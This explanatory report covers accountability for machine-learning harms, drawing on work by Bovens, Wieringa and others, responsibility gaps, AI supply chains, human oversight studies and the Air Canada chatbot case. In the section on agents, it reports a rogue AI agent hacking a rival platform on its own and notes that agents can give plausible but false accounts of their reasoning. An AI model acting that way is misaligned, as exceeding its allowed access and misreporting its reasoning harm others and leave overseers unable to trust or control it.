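# Algorithmic accountability: who answers for harm done by machine learning systems, and who checks them

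## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for an algorithm?

Algorithmic accountability is the question of who must answer for what an algorithm does, to whom, and with what consequences. An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer follows to solve a problem. Most of the current debate concerns machine learning systems, which get their rules from patterns in past data, so often no programmer wrote the rule that harmed someone. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, governments use them to select benefit claims for fraud checks, and doctors use them to look for tumours in scans. The philosophers, lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists who write about the subject do not all mean the same thing by "accountability".

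In an invented case, a hospital group hiring a payroll manager rents a screening tool from a software vendor. The tool scores each application from 0 to 100, and the hospital's head of personnel has set it to reject everyone below 70. One applicant has the right qualification and nine years' experience in the job, but she spent two years out of work caring for her father. The tool's model, which the vendor trained on other firms' hiring records, lowers scores for such gaps. She scores 61 and gets an automatic rejection the same evening. The hospital can say it only rented the tool, while the vendor can reply that it only supplied the tool and the hospital chose the cutoff.

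### Actor and forum

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wrote a definition of accountability that has shaped much of this field. He wanted a way to tell whether European Union officials answered to anybody. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Either side can be a person or an institution. A forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist.

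Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include consequences. Some think explanation and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them, even if never used, distinguishes answering to someone from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" so that his definition covers ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Lindberg, a critic of Bovens, allows sanctions on narrower grounds. In his definition, as Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021) give it in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models*, the party owed the account may punish a failure to inform or explain. Read strictly, that would let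 a regulator punish the hospital for stonewalling, but not for a poor choice of cut-off that it had fully explained.

*What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020), a review from Bovens's own university, Utrecht, applies his scheme to algorithms. Wieringa gathered 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018, picked out 93 core ones and sorted their arguments under five headings: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the account and its criteria, and the consequences.

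The actor is the hardest element to identify in the rejected applicant's case. Wieringa distinguishes the people who decide on a system from those who develop it and those who use it, and any of them might answer as individuals or through their organisation. A forum could hold the hospital group accountable as a legal body, without having to find out who did what. It could also call the chief executive, or judge each person by their own contribution, which Bovens thinks is the fairest approach but requires the most investigation. The literature Wieringa reviews suggests, as a rule of thumb, that developers have more to answer for when they withhold more choices from users. By that rule, the hospital has to justify the cut-off of 70, because it could change it, while the vendor has to answer for the penalty for career gaps, which the hospital could neither see nor change.

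Possible forums include the applicant herself, an employment tribunal, an equality regulator and the local paper. They need to know much more than how the model works. Wieringa wants an account that covers a system's planning, design and use. The hospital would have to explain why it wanted a tool and whether anyone reads applications that score below the cutoff. Recruiters choose among applicants who score above 70, so the tool only advises on those cases, but it decided hers with no human involved. The vendor would have to say which records it trained the model on, what error rate it considered acceptable, and who in the company made that decision.

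The questions and the verdict come next. Wieringa points out that information, discussion and consequences can vary separately, so the hospital might send forty pages of information but refuse to take any questions. The consequences could be a new review of her application, compensation, the end of the vendor's contract, or an embarrassing headline.

### Cause, blame, payment and openness

Several neighbouring ideas get mixed up with accountability, and each can turn up without it.

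Causal responsibility is the most basic of them. Computer scientists sometimes set out causes in a structural causal model, which consists of a set U of outside variables that the model takes as given, a set V of inside variables that it explains, and a set F of functions that determine each inside variable from the others. In the hospital's case, s is the applicant's score and r is her rejection, with r = 1 if s < 70 and r = 0 otherwise. This model leaves out the head of personnel, who is included among the causes only if 70 is replaced with a variable c that somebody chose. Poechhacker and Kacianka make the same point with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In one diagram the safety driver can change the car's path directly, and in another only through the software. In a third, no arrow leads from the driver to the path, so the driver is not among those who might answer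 for the death. Drawing such a diagram forces people to state their assumptions, but it doesn't establish which diagram is right. Nor does everyone who helped cause a harm owe an account of it. The firms whose old hiring records led the model to mark down career gaps helped cause the rejection, but the applicant has no claim on them for an explanation.

Moral responsibility requires fault as well as causation, at least on Joel Feinberg's account of blame, which much of this literature borrows. An engineer at the vendor who spotted the gap penalty and kept quiet is to blame, but answers to no one if nobody finds out. The hospital's chief executive may never have heard of the tool and still have to explain it to a tribunal. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) notes that institutions also pick out accountable actors for their ability to pay, their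 ability to explain or their place in the hierarchy. Philosophers dispute whether anyone meets the conditions for blame when a learned system errs, a problem they call the responsibility gap, but a forum can demand an account before that dispute is settled.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers often confuse it with responsibility and so lose sight of answerability. Suppose the hospital settles with the applicant out of court, and both sides agree to keep silent. She gets money but no explanation, and the tool keeps rejecting people. After an ombudsman's inquiry, the hospital might instead explain itself in full and pay nothing. Strict liability separates liability further from answerability, because a party pays even though nobody has shown a fault. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless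 favour it for some harms, because it moves the cost of "bad luck" from victims to those best placed to prevent it.

Transparency is the idea people most often confuse with accountability. Suppose the vendor publishes a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, training data and test results. The card shows that the model agrees with human recruiters on 91 per cent of applications, but on only 78 per cent of those with a career gap. This disclosure is candid but changes nothing, because the applicant does not know which tool the hospital uses, the regulator has no power to question vendors, and the hospital never read the card. Bovens calls openness only a prerequisite for accountability, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Kemper and Kolkman's *Transparent to whom* (2018) adds that the audience must understand the material well enough to criticise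 it. Accountability is also possible without publicity. An inspector who reads the vendor's confidential test records and orders a change has held the vendor to account, even if the public never sees the records.

An explanation of the output can fall short in a similar way. Some techniques vary the inputs to a model and report which change would have altered the result, for example that the applicant would have scored 74 without the two-year gap. She then knows what lowered her score, but not why caring for a parent should count against a payroll manager, or who thought it should. Wieringa describes transparency as an invitation to look for yourself, and accountability as "let me tell you how it works, and why". Even if nobody can explain how the tool produced the score, the hospital can still answer for why it bought such a tool.

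### A virtue or a mechanism

So far, this report has treated accountability as a relationship between two parties, but in everyday use the word often describes one party alone, as when a company promises to "behave accountably". Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, blamed much scholarly confusion on this double use. He distinguished accountability as a virtue, meaning openness, fairness and a sense of responsibility in the actor, from accountability as a mechanism, in which the actor answers to someone else. Politicians often use the word to mean the virtue. Bovens cites a survey that found it in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress from 2001 to 2006. Most of those bills hardly used the word again and did not define it.

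Accountability as a virtue has no settled standard. Around 1940, the political scientist Herman Finer held that a civil servant's highest virtue was obedience to the government of the day, while Carl Friedrich wanted officials to respond to widely felt public needs. A vendor that calls itself accountable can choose whichever standard suits it and then judge its own conduct.

If accountability means answering to somebody, it matters who that is. Suppose the vendor sets up an ethics panel, appoints and pays its members, and can dismiss them. The panel hears the applicant's complaint, questions the engineers and finds for the vendor. This seems to meet every part of the definition, but the vendor could have blocked any verdict it disliked, so a verdict in its favour is very weak evidence that the complaint was unfounded. Bovens reports that legal scholars who study accountability mechanisms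 therefore ask whether the forum is independent enough of the actor and has serious powers to investigate and punish. Scholars who study accountability as a virtue have no reason to ask this, because someone can have the virtue without answering to a forum.

There is still a good case for accountability as a virtue. A forum mostly works after the fact, and it knows only what it manages to find out. An engineer who sees the gap penalty in testing could perhaps remove it in an afternoon, before the vendor has sold any licences, while a tribunal might hear of it thousands of rejections later, if at all. The law also leaves a lot to developers. It sets no general level of acceptable error, and specifications often do not say how to balance one kind of error against another, so developers have to notice that they face an ethical choice before anyone can discuss it. Wieringa also reports the view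 that outside accountability only works where an organisation has accountability practices of its own. Without test records and someone in charge of them, the tribunal would have little to examine.

Outside scrutiny also has drawbacks. Bovens describes an "accountability trap", in which officials under constant examination get better at satisfying the examiners without getting better at their jobs. People also learn less from their mistakes when they expect punishment for admitting them.

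These are strong reasons to want conscientious engineers, but such engineers do not help much when their manager decides that the fix can wait until after the launch, since nobody outside the company would know about the decision. Bovens treats the mechanism as a way to keep officials virtuous, and this seems right for vendors too.

### Why nobody steps forward

In her 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described accountable people as those who step forward to answer for harm that is their fault. She worried that fewer and fewer people would do so as computers spread, and she named four barriers to accountability. In 2022, she and three co-authors re-examined those barriers in the context of machine learning (Cooper et al., 2022).

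The hospital and the vendor have already run into the barrier of "many hands," and machine learning involves even more people. One group frames the task and chooses the data, another picks and trains the model, and others monitor it. The vendor may have started from a general-purpose model trained by many people at a large technology company who never imagined its use in a hospital payroll office. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through these layers as a solvable technical problem.

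Nissenbaum used "bugs" to mean the habit of treating software errors as inevitable and outside anyone's control. In 1996 this was often an excuse. It has become more plausible since, because statistical models do make errors at some rate, and experts expect them to. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is right 94 per cent of the time, in tests and in use. Its makers can attribute every missed tumour to the expected 6 per cent error rate. The reply is that people chose to accept that error rate and can be held accountable for doing so.

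People use the computer as a scapegoat when they tell someone that "the system" turned them down. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The newer variant blames the user. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which has blamed drivers after accidents with its Autopilot driving feature. The vendor would be doing much the same if it said that the hospital had misused a sound product by setting the cut-off at 70.

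The last is ownership without liability: software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for them in the terms of service. A vendor can cite trade secrets to keep an independent auditor out, and the contract that protects its model may also leave a hospital that uses it liable for any claims.

All of these barriers can change. Many researchers treated discrimination by models as a defect that developers ought to fix, though they could have dismissed the models as buggy or blamed the mathematics. Cooper and colleagues take this as evidence that expectations can shift.

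### What an audit adds

Nissenbaum wrote about software in general. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism, did much to popularize the phrase "algorithmic accountability" in the 2010s. He was interested in what outsiders could find out for themselves. In *How Journalists Can Systematically Critique Algorithms*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) suggest that reporters without strong technical tools break an algorithm into its design, inputs, calculation and output, and look for the harm each could do. With the hospital's tool, a reporter might ask why resemblance to past hires should count as merit (design), or who checks the emails before they go out (output).

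An audit is the more formal version of this work. It assesses a system or an organisation against stated expectations so that someone can answer for the result. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself, as when the vendor's own staff run test applications through the model. In a second-party audit, a customer or contractor with a stake in the auditee (the organisation under examination) does the work. This might be the hospital, testing the tool before it renews the contract, or a consultancy that hopes for more of the vendor's business. In a third-party audit, an outsider with no such stake examines the organisation or its system. This is perhaps a university group that submits pairs of applications identical except for a career gap. The hospital is in an awkward position because it can audit the vendor but must itself answer to the applicant.

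Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that a first-party audit can have value for accountability, depending on how much power and independence the unit that runs it has. When a product team checks its own product, Diakopoulos prefers to call it "evaluation" or "assurance."

Writers differ on whether an audit amounts to accountability. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) defines an audit as the action that fulfils accountability for an algorithmic decision. Diakopoulos holds that an audit only produces information, which a forum then has to understand and use. Bovens's definition supports Diakopoulos's view. If the university group finds that a career gap lowers an applicant's score by 13 points, and the vendor files the report without acting on it, nobody has had to justify anything or face consequences. Bovens does count official auditors among his forums, but they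 usually rely on a parliament or a court to impose consequences.

The information can also go out of date quickly, as Facchini's results show. The study audited four commercial language models in September 2025 for bias in a simulated investment decision, with founders who differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the access route the audit used. The fourth had the same name and still favored graduates of elite universities, about four fifths as strongly as before. If the vendor's tool runs on a rented model like these, the hospital may have to defend a rejection with an audit of a model that no longer exists, and neither the hospital nor the applicant could tell.

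## Who is to blame when a learned system causes harm?

A tribunal might get full and honest explanations from the hospital and the vendor and still find nobody who deserves blame for rejecting the payroll applicant. Perhaps the vendor's engineers tested their tool with care, the head of personnel followed their advice on cut-offs, and the penalty for career gaps came out of old hiring records without anyone intending it. Some philosophers think that machine learning makes such cases common. This responsibility gap owes its name to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. The argument for it, which Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extended to weapons, goes like this:

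- People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
- Nobody controls or foresees in detail what a learning system does.
- The system itself cannot deserve blame.
- Therefore, when a learning system causes harm, nobody deserves blame.

### The lift and the bomber

Matthias thinks that whoever controls an ordinary machine is to blame for the harm it causes. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described takes control from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house with a candle has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer.

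A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour can change after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts to the traffic in an office tower to shorten the average wait. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had since adapted to that building. Its engineers could not have removed every error in advance either, because such a lift learns by trial and error. Even a proof that the average wait will eventually reach a minimum would not rule out any particular failure. Neural networks make errors harder to foresee, because engineers cannot tell what a network has learned by reading its numerical weights and have to infer it from tests.

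Matthias thinks one obvious remedy, having a person watch the machine, often fails because the machine has more information than that person or works too fast. Nobody can follow sixteen lifts serving ninety floors in real time. If a cancer-detection program is meant for rural clinics without a pathologist, no pathologist will be there to check it.

Sparrow imagines a pilotless aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may not be to blame, because they may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and Sparrow thinks blaming them for a truly autonomous machine would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer seems easier to blame, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees that this comparison fits the weapons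 of his day, but thinks blaming the officer becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them and understand too little to deserve punishment. He argues that in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death, so armies should not use these weapons. Matthias doesn't think society can give up its learning machines, and he asks for new moral and legal rules instead.

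The argument works only if blame requires the kind of control and foresight that nobody has, which is doubtful. No one at the vendor could have predicted that this applicant would score 61, but anyone who builds hiring tools for a living knows that a model trained on old decisions will tend to repeat them. Blame does not require detailed foresight. A man who fires into a crowd is to blame even though he does not know whom he will hit. The lift company could likewise have programmed a maximum wait of five minutes without predicting a single journey. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls that "a different point". I think it is the main point, or at least the one a tribunal would ask about.

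His lift also keeps learning while people ride in it, whereas the weights of the hospital's tool stay fixed until the vendor's next update, so the vendor can test the exact version that will reject people. The gap remains in a smaller class of cases, where careful people built and tested a system and it then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect.

### Replies to the argument

One common reply is that a person can be to blame for a harm they couldn't control when it happened, if they controlled an earlier decision that led to it. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when it leaves the road, but he did control how much he drank. Similarly, we can trace an automatic rejection back to the decision to automate rejections. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke gives a related answer to Sparrow, spreading responsibility through the military chain of command.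 But tracing finds someone to blame only if the earlier decision was a bad one, so it finds no one when a hospital asked the right questions, got sensible answers and was unlucky.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle alone, makes no effort to anticipate its risks, and puts it on the road, where it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not control or predict what it did. So a responsibility gap can open only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs asks those who believe in gaps to say exactly what conduct a machine's autonomy is supposed to excuse. He doesn't deny that gaps exist, but he thinks they matter little. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, worry that people who can escape blame have less reason to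 prevent harm. Königs replies that careless people do not escape blame, so they still have a reason to take care.

This is correct but incomplete, because it depends on knowing what counts as taking care. Simpson and Müller, philosophers whom both papers discuss, compare learning systems to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, namely that someone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. Königs also simplifies the case by imagining a lone engineer, to keep the problem of many hands out of the discussion. When six firms contribute to a system, each can be a little careless, and the careless ones have good reason to withhold their test records.

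In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener argues that people can be answerable for a harm without being at fault. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and drove on. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it. On Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. The driver can still escape blame by showing that he took care, which would not be a defence under strict legal liability.

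Applied to AI, this view makes many people answerable for the same harm. Kiener describes a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds the car up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and neither person was at fault, but both have to answer for it. People who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and it may be appropriate to question them first.

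Kiener rejects the first premise only by changing its subject from blame to answerability, which doesn't require control and foresight. Blame may well require them, so his view is compatible with a gap in blame. His view also has a result that looks odd. If Carol had designed a faulty backup system that would have caused the same crash, but Dan's settings caused it first, Kiener holds that only Dan is answerable. An investigator would surely want to hear from Carol too, to help prevent another crash.

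Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he treats holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that people can adapt to new technologies, so the strict conditions in the first premise misrepresent it. But a flexible practice can also lead people to hold the wrong person responsible. John Danaher questions whether a gap is bad, without disputing the premises. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some choices wrong somebody whatever one does, and that handing a few of them to machines may spare people a heavy burden. That might apply to a doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients, but it's less persuasive for ordinary hiring decisions.

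Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that this debate has concentrated on a single gap when there are at least four. The one Matthias described is a gap in culpability, or deserved blame. A gap in moral accountability opens when people can no longer explain their decisions to each other, as when a doctor passes on a program's diagnosis but cannot explain the basis for it to the patient. A gap in public accountability opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from the state. Caseworkers used to have discretion over benefit claims, but that discretion now often lies with programmers and data analysts whom the claimant never meets, some of them at private contractors. The last gap is in active responsibility, which concerns people's duties before anything goes wrong. Their example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that protecting users' privacy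 is not her job.

Separating the gaps shows why a remedy for one can leave the others open. A more explainable model would help the doctor but would do nothing for the manager's conscience. A new compensation rule might pay a claimant without giving her any reasons. The authors also reject the idea that machine learning is the only source of such gaps, because bureaucracies created them long before it. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing whole arrangements of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and suit what people can actually do. They only outline this proposal, and they don't yet specify who owes what when several organisations share the control.

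### How a supply chain separates control from knowledge

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe an industry with more parties than the one manufacturer and one operator that Matthias and Sparrow mostly assumed. Large providers such as Amazon and Microsoft run models on their own servers, and customers build products that send in data and get results back, without ever possessing the model. For example, one company repackaged Amazon's facial recognition in exam-monitoring software that it sold to universities. Providers may not have heard of the products that use their models. They make few checks on who their customers are or what they intend, and they give smaller customers a standard contract. As a result, each party may have little idea of what happens even one or two steps away in the supply chain, a problem that Cobbe and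 colleagues call the "accountability horizon".

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, set out who knows what along such a chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. The firm that adapts the model for a particular job is often smaller and less skilled, yet it makes choices much closer to the harm. The organisation that buys the finished product understands what is at stake but may never hear about weaknesses that others found. Some of this ignorance is due to commercial secrecy, but sometimes nobody knows about a risk because it arises only when the components run together. This may be the best real example of a responsibility gap, since the combination can fail even if each firm tests its own part properly.

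Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI, but give suppliers a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Microsoft, which sells AI models, funded the research, though the proposal would extend some responsibility to suppliers. The four criteria also work reasonably well as a test of moral blame.

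By that test, a developer deserves blame for undisclosed weaknesses that it knew about or that ordinary testing would have revealed. It deserves much less blame for a use it had no reason to expect. A contract clause forbidding some use is a weak excuse if the developer knows half its customers ignore the clause.

A data supplier decides which records to include and how to describe them, but rarely sees what anyone builds with them. If it removed every part-time worker from a set of hiring records and sold the rest as representative, it deserves blame for misleading its buyers. If it described the records accurately, the buyers had the information they needed. The line between supplier and user is not always clear. Cobbe and colleagues note that customers' data often flows back into a provider's services, so a hospital that used a faulty tool may be helping to train the next version.

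The deployer chose to use the system and where to use it, and can usually switch it off. Ignorance does not excuse a hospital that never asked for the error rates, though it might excuse one that asked and got a misleading answer. An individual user, such as a recruiter reading the scores, has even less control and deserves blame mostly for ignoring instructions or warnings that made sense.

A corporation can be at fault even when no single employee is. Suppose the vendor's testers had noticed the career-gap penalty, its sales staff knew that hospitals employ many people returning from caring for relatives, and no procedure brought these facts together. The company had the knowledge it needed, and its managers could have created the procedure. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute rejects group responsibility for AI on the grounds that the people involved share only a connection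 to a machine, and that they come and go. This is a good objection to blaming a loose collection of engineers, data labellers and recruiters at four different firms, but a weaker one to blaming a company, which keeps its files, policies and budget when staff leave. But blaming the company shouldn't protect a manager who overruled a warning.

All of this assumes that an investigator can find out who supplied what. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says that research documenting the relationships between organisations in these chains is relatively underdeveloped. Some apparent gaps in responsibility are probably due to missing records.

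### Agents, and blaming the machine

AI agents stretch the second premise further because they choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the human user sets, from the solution, which the agent works out. An agent may buy things, contact other systems or recruit other agents, and its behaviour can change gradually as it works. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in The Times that, according to OpenAI, a rogue AI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

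Reed and colleagues think AI agents are less predictable than employees, which complicates treating an organisation that uses agents like an employer, who answers for what its staff do. An agent from an outside developer may take risks that the organisation using it would not accept, and it may give a plausible but false account of its reasoning. They quote a 2026 review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which warned that regulators might be unable to identify a responsible party when firms delegate decisions to agents.

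Still, everyone in the business now knows that agents are unpredictable, and knowing this is a kind of foresight. A person decides which accounts an agent can reach, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask. If the hospital let an agent reject applicants and email them without supervision, it could hardly claim to be surprised when some rejections were absurd. Blame is harder to assign when the hospital's agent recruits another company's agent, which the hospital never chose and may not be able to identify afterwards.

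Sparrow doubts that blaming the machine itself could fill the gap, because he doubts that a machine could ever be punished. He considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or giving it electric shocks. He thinks none of these would count as punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy, or to remorse if we had punished the wrong one. If robots could suffer like that, we would have to care about their deaths too, so sending them to war would no longer spare us the loss of soldiers.

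Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, sets a lower bar, drawing on recent theories of responsibility to argue that we might hold AI systems responsible in some ways. Current models can give reasons when asked, which is a little like answering for a decision, but a stated reason is worth little if it may have no connection to what produced the decision. A developer that retrains a faulty model is repairing it, much as one repairs a lift. A further, practical objection is that a machine has no money to compensate anyone and no reputation to protect, so blaming it mostly helps the people who could have built or used it differently. The third premise therefore seems sound for today's systems, which leaves people as the candidates for blame.

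### The person in the loop

Blame very often falls on the person closest to the machine. Organisations commonly appoint someone to supervise an automated system, approve its decisions or take over in an emergency. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that these people are often blamed for failures even though they had little of the control their role implies. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technological system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

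Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and got it wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the filter that set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running. Elish objects that the public account concentrated on the operators' mistakes and left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant, though she doesn't claim that the operators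 did nothing wrong.

The Uber crash whose causes Poechhacker and Kacianka diagrammed is a more recent test of her idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the test car, a Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one.

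Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had a television programme streaming on her phone and kept looking down. The safety board named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to guard against drivers growing complacent, as a contributing factor. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

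The evidence indicates that Vasquez was at fault, so she is not a pure scapegoat. But people are bad at watching a car drive itself correctly for hours, and Uber knew or should have known this when it removed the second crew member. Uber also chose to rely on her as the last safeguard after disabling another one. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, whose failure a camera had recorded, which is roughly the pattern Elish predicted.

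Governments have nevertheless made human oversight a standard safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence mostly suggests they can't. He concluded that such policies can do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto front-line staff. He would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both claims to democratic review.

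Experiments since then have mostly supported his pessimism. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience got about 80 per cent of the scans right when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced group got only 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent. Even specialists, then, find it hard to disregard a wrong suggestion. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 scans, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the study doesn't measure how many cancers doctors miss in practice.

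The same seems to be true of hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. They picked candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no system or an unbiased one. When the system favoured one race, they followed it up to 90 per cent of the time. A recruiter who reviewed the hospital's rejections might therefore confirm most of them, and the hospital could then call each one a human decision.

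Explanations of a model's output have a mixed record of helping overseers. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians on descriptions of patients with respiratory failure. A deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop.

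*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. Oversight is therefore most likely to work when the overseer could have done the task well without help. Unfortunately, organisations tend to buy AI systems for tasks their overseers could not do well alone, or for tasks they no longer want to pay capable people to do.

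Whether an overseer can fairly carry responsibility depends on the conditions of her job, and the most basic of these is time. If the hospital gives a recruiter 300 automatic rejections to review in three hours, she has 36 seconds for each. She also needs to be competent enough to judge an application properly without the tool. She needs to see the application itself and know the kinds of mistake the tool is known to make, because a score of 61 alone gives her no basis for disagreeing. She must also have the power to overrule the tool. A recruiter who has to justify every reversal to her manager, but never an approval, will soon learn to approve the tool's rejections.

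If these conditions hold, she can fairly be blamed for careless reviewing, but not for the tool's design. Otherwise, whoever designed her job is mainly to blame for a missed error. The hospital could check whether the conditions hold by adding some rejections it knows are wrong to her queue. If she catches only two out of ten, the hospital should not describe her review as a safeguard.

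## Whom does the law make pay?

A court can order the hospital or its vendor to pay the payroll applicant without deciding whether anyone is morally to blame. But she needs a claim the law recognises, and she has to prove each part of it, often with evidence the other side holds. Her main options are negligence, product liability and discrimination law.

### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and thereby caused her a loss the law compensates. To prove causation, she generally has to show that the loss would not have happened otherwise and that it was of a foreseeable kind.

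A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia applied these rules to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after the journey. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated this policy.

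The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes financial loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers also found that the customer reasonably relied on the answer, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

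This case was easy to prove because Moffatt had a screenshot of the false statement and the airline's own policy contradicted it. Nobody needed to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada supplied no information about that. Rivers found the airline careless without hearing how it had tested the chatbot, which comes close to treating a wrong answer as proof of carelessness. Other courts might require more evidence, and a small-claims decision does not bind them.

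The payroll applicant would have a harder time. To show that the vendor was careless, she would need its test records and some agreed standard to compare them with. She would also have to show what she lost because of the career-gap penalty. Without it she would have scored 74 and passed the cut-off, but the recruiters might still have preferred someone else, so she can prove only that she lost a chance at the job. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases unless the two sides had a close relationship. Air Canada had one with its customer, but the vendor has never dealt with the applicant.

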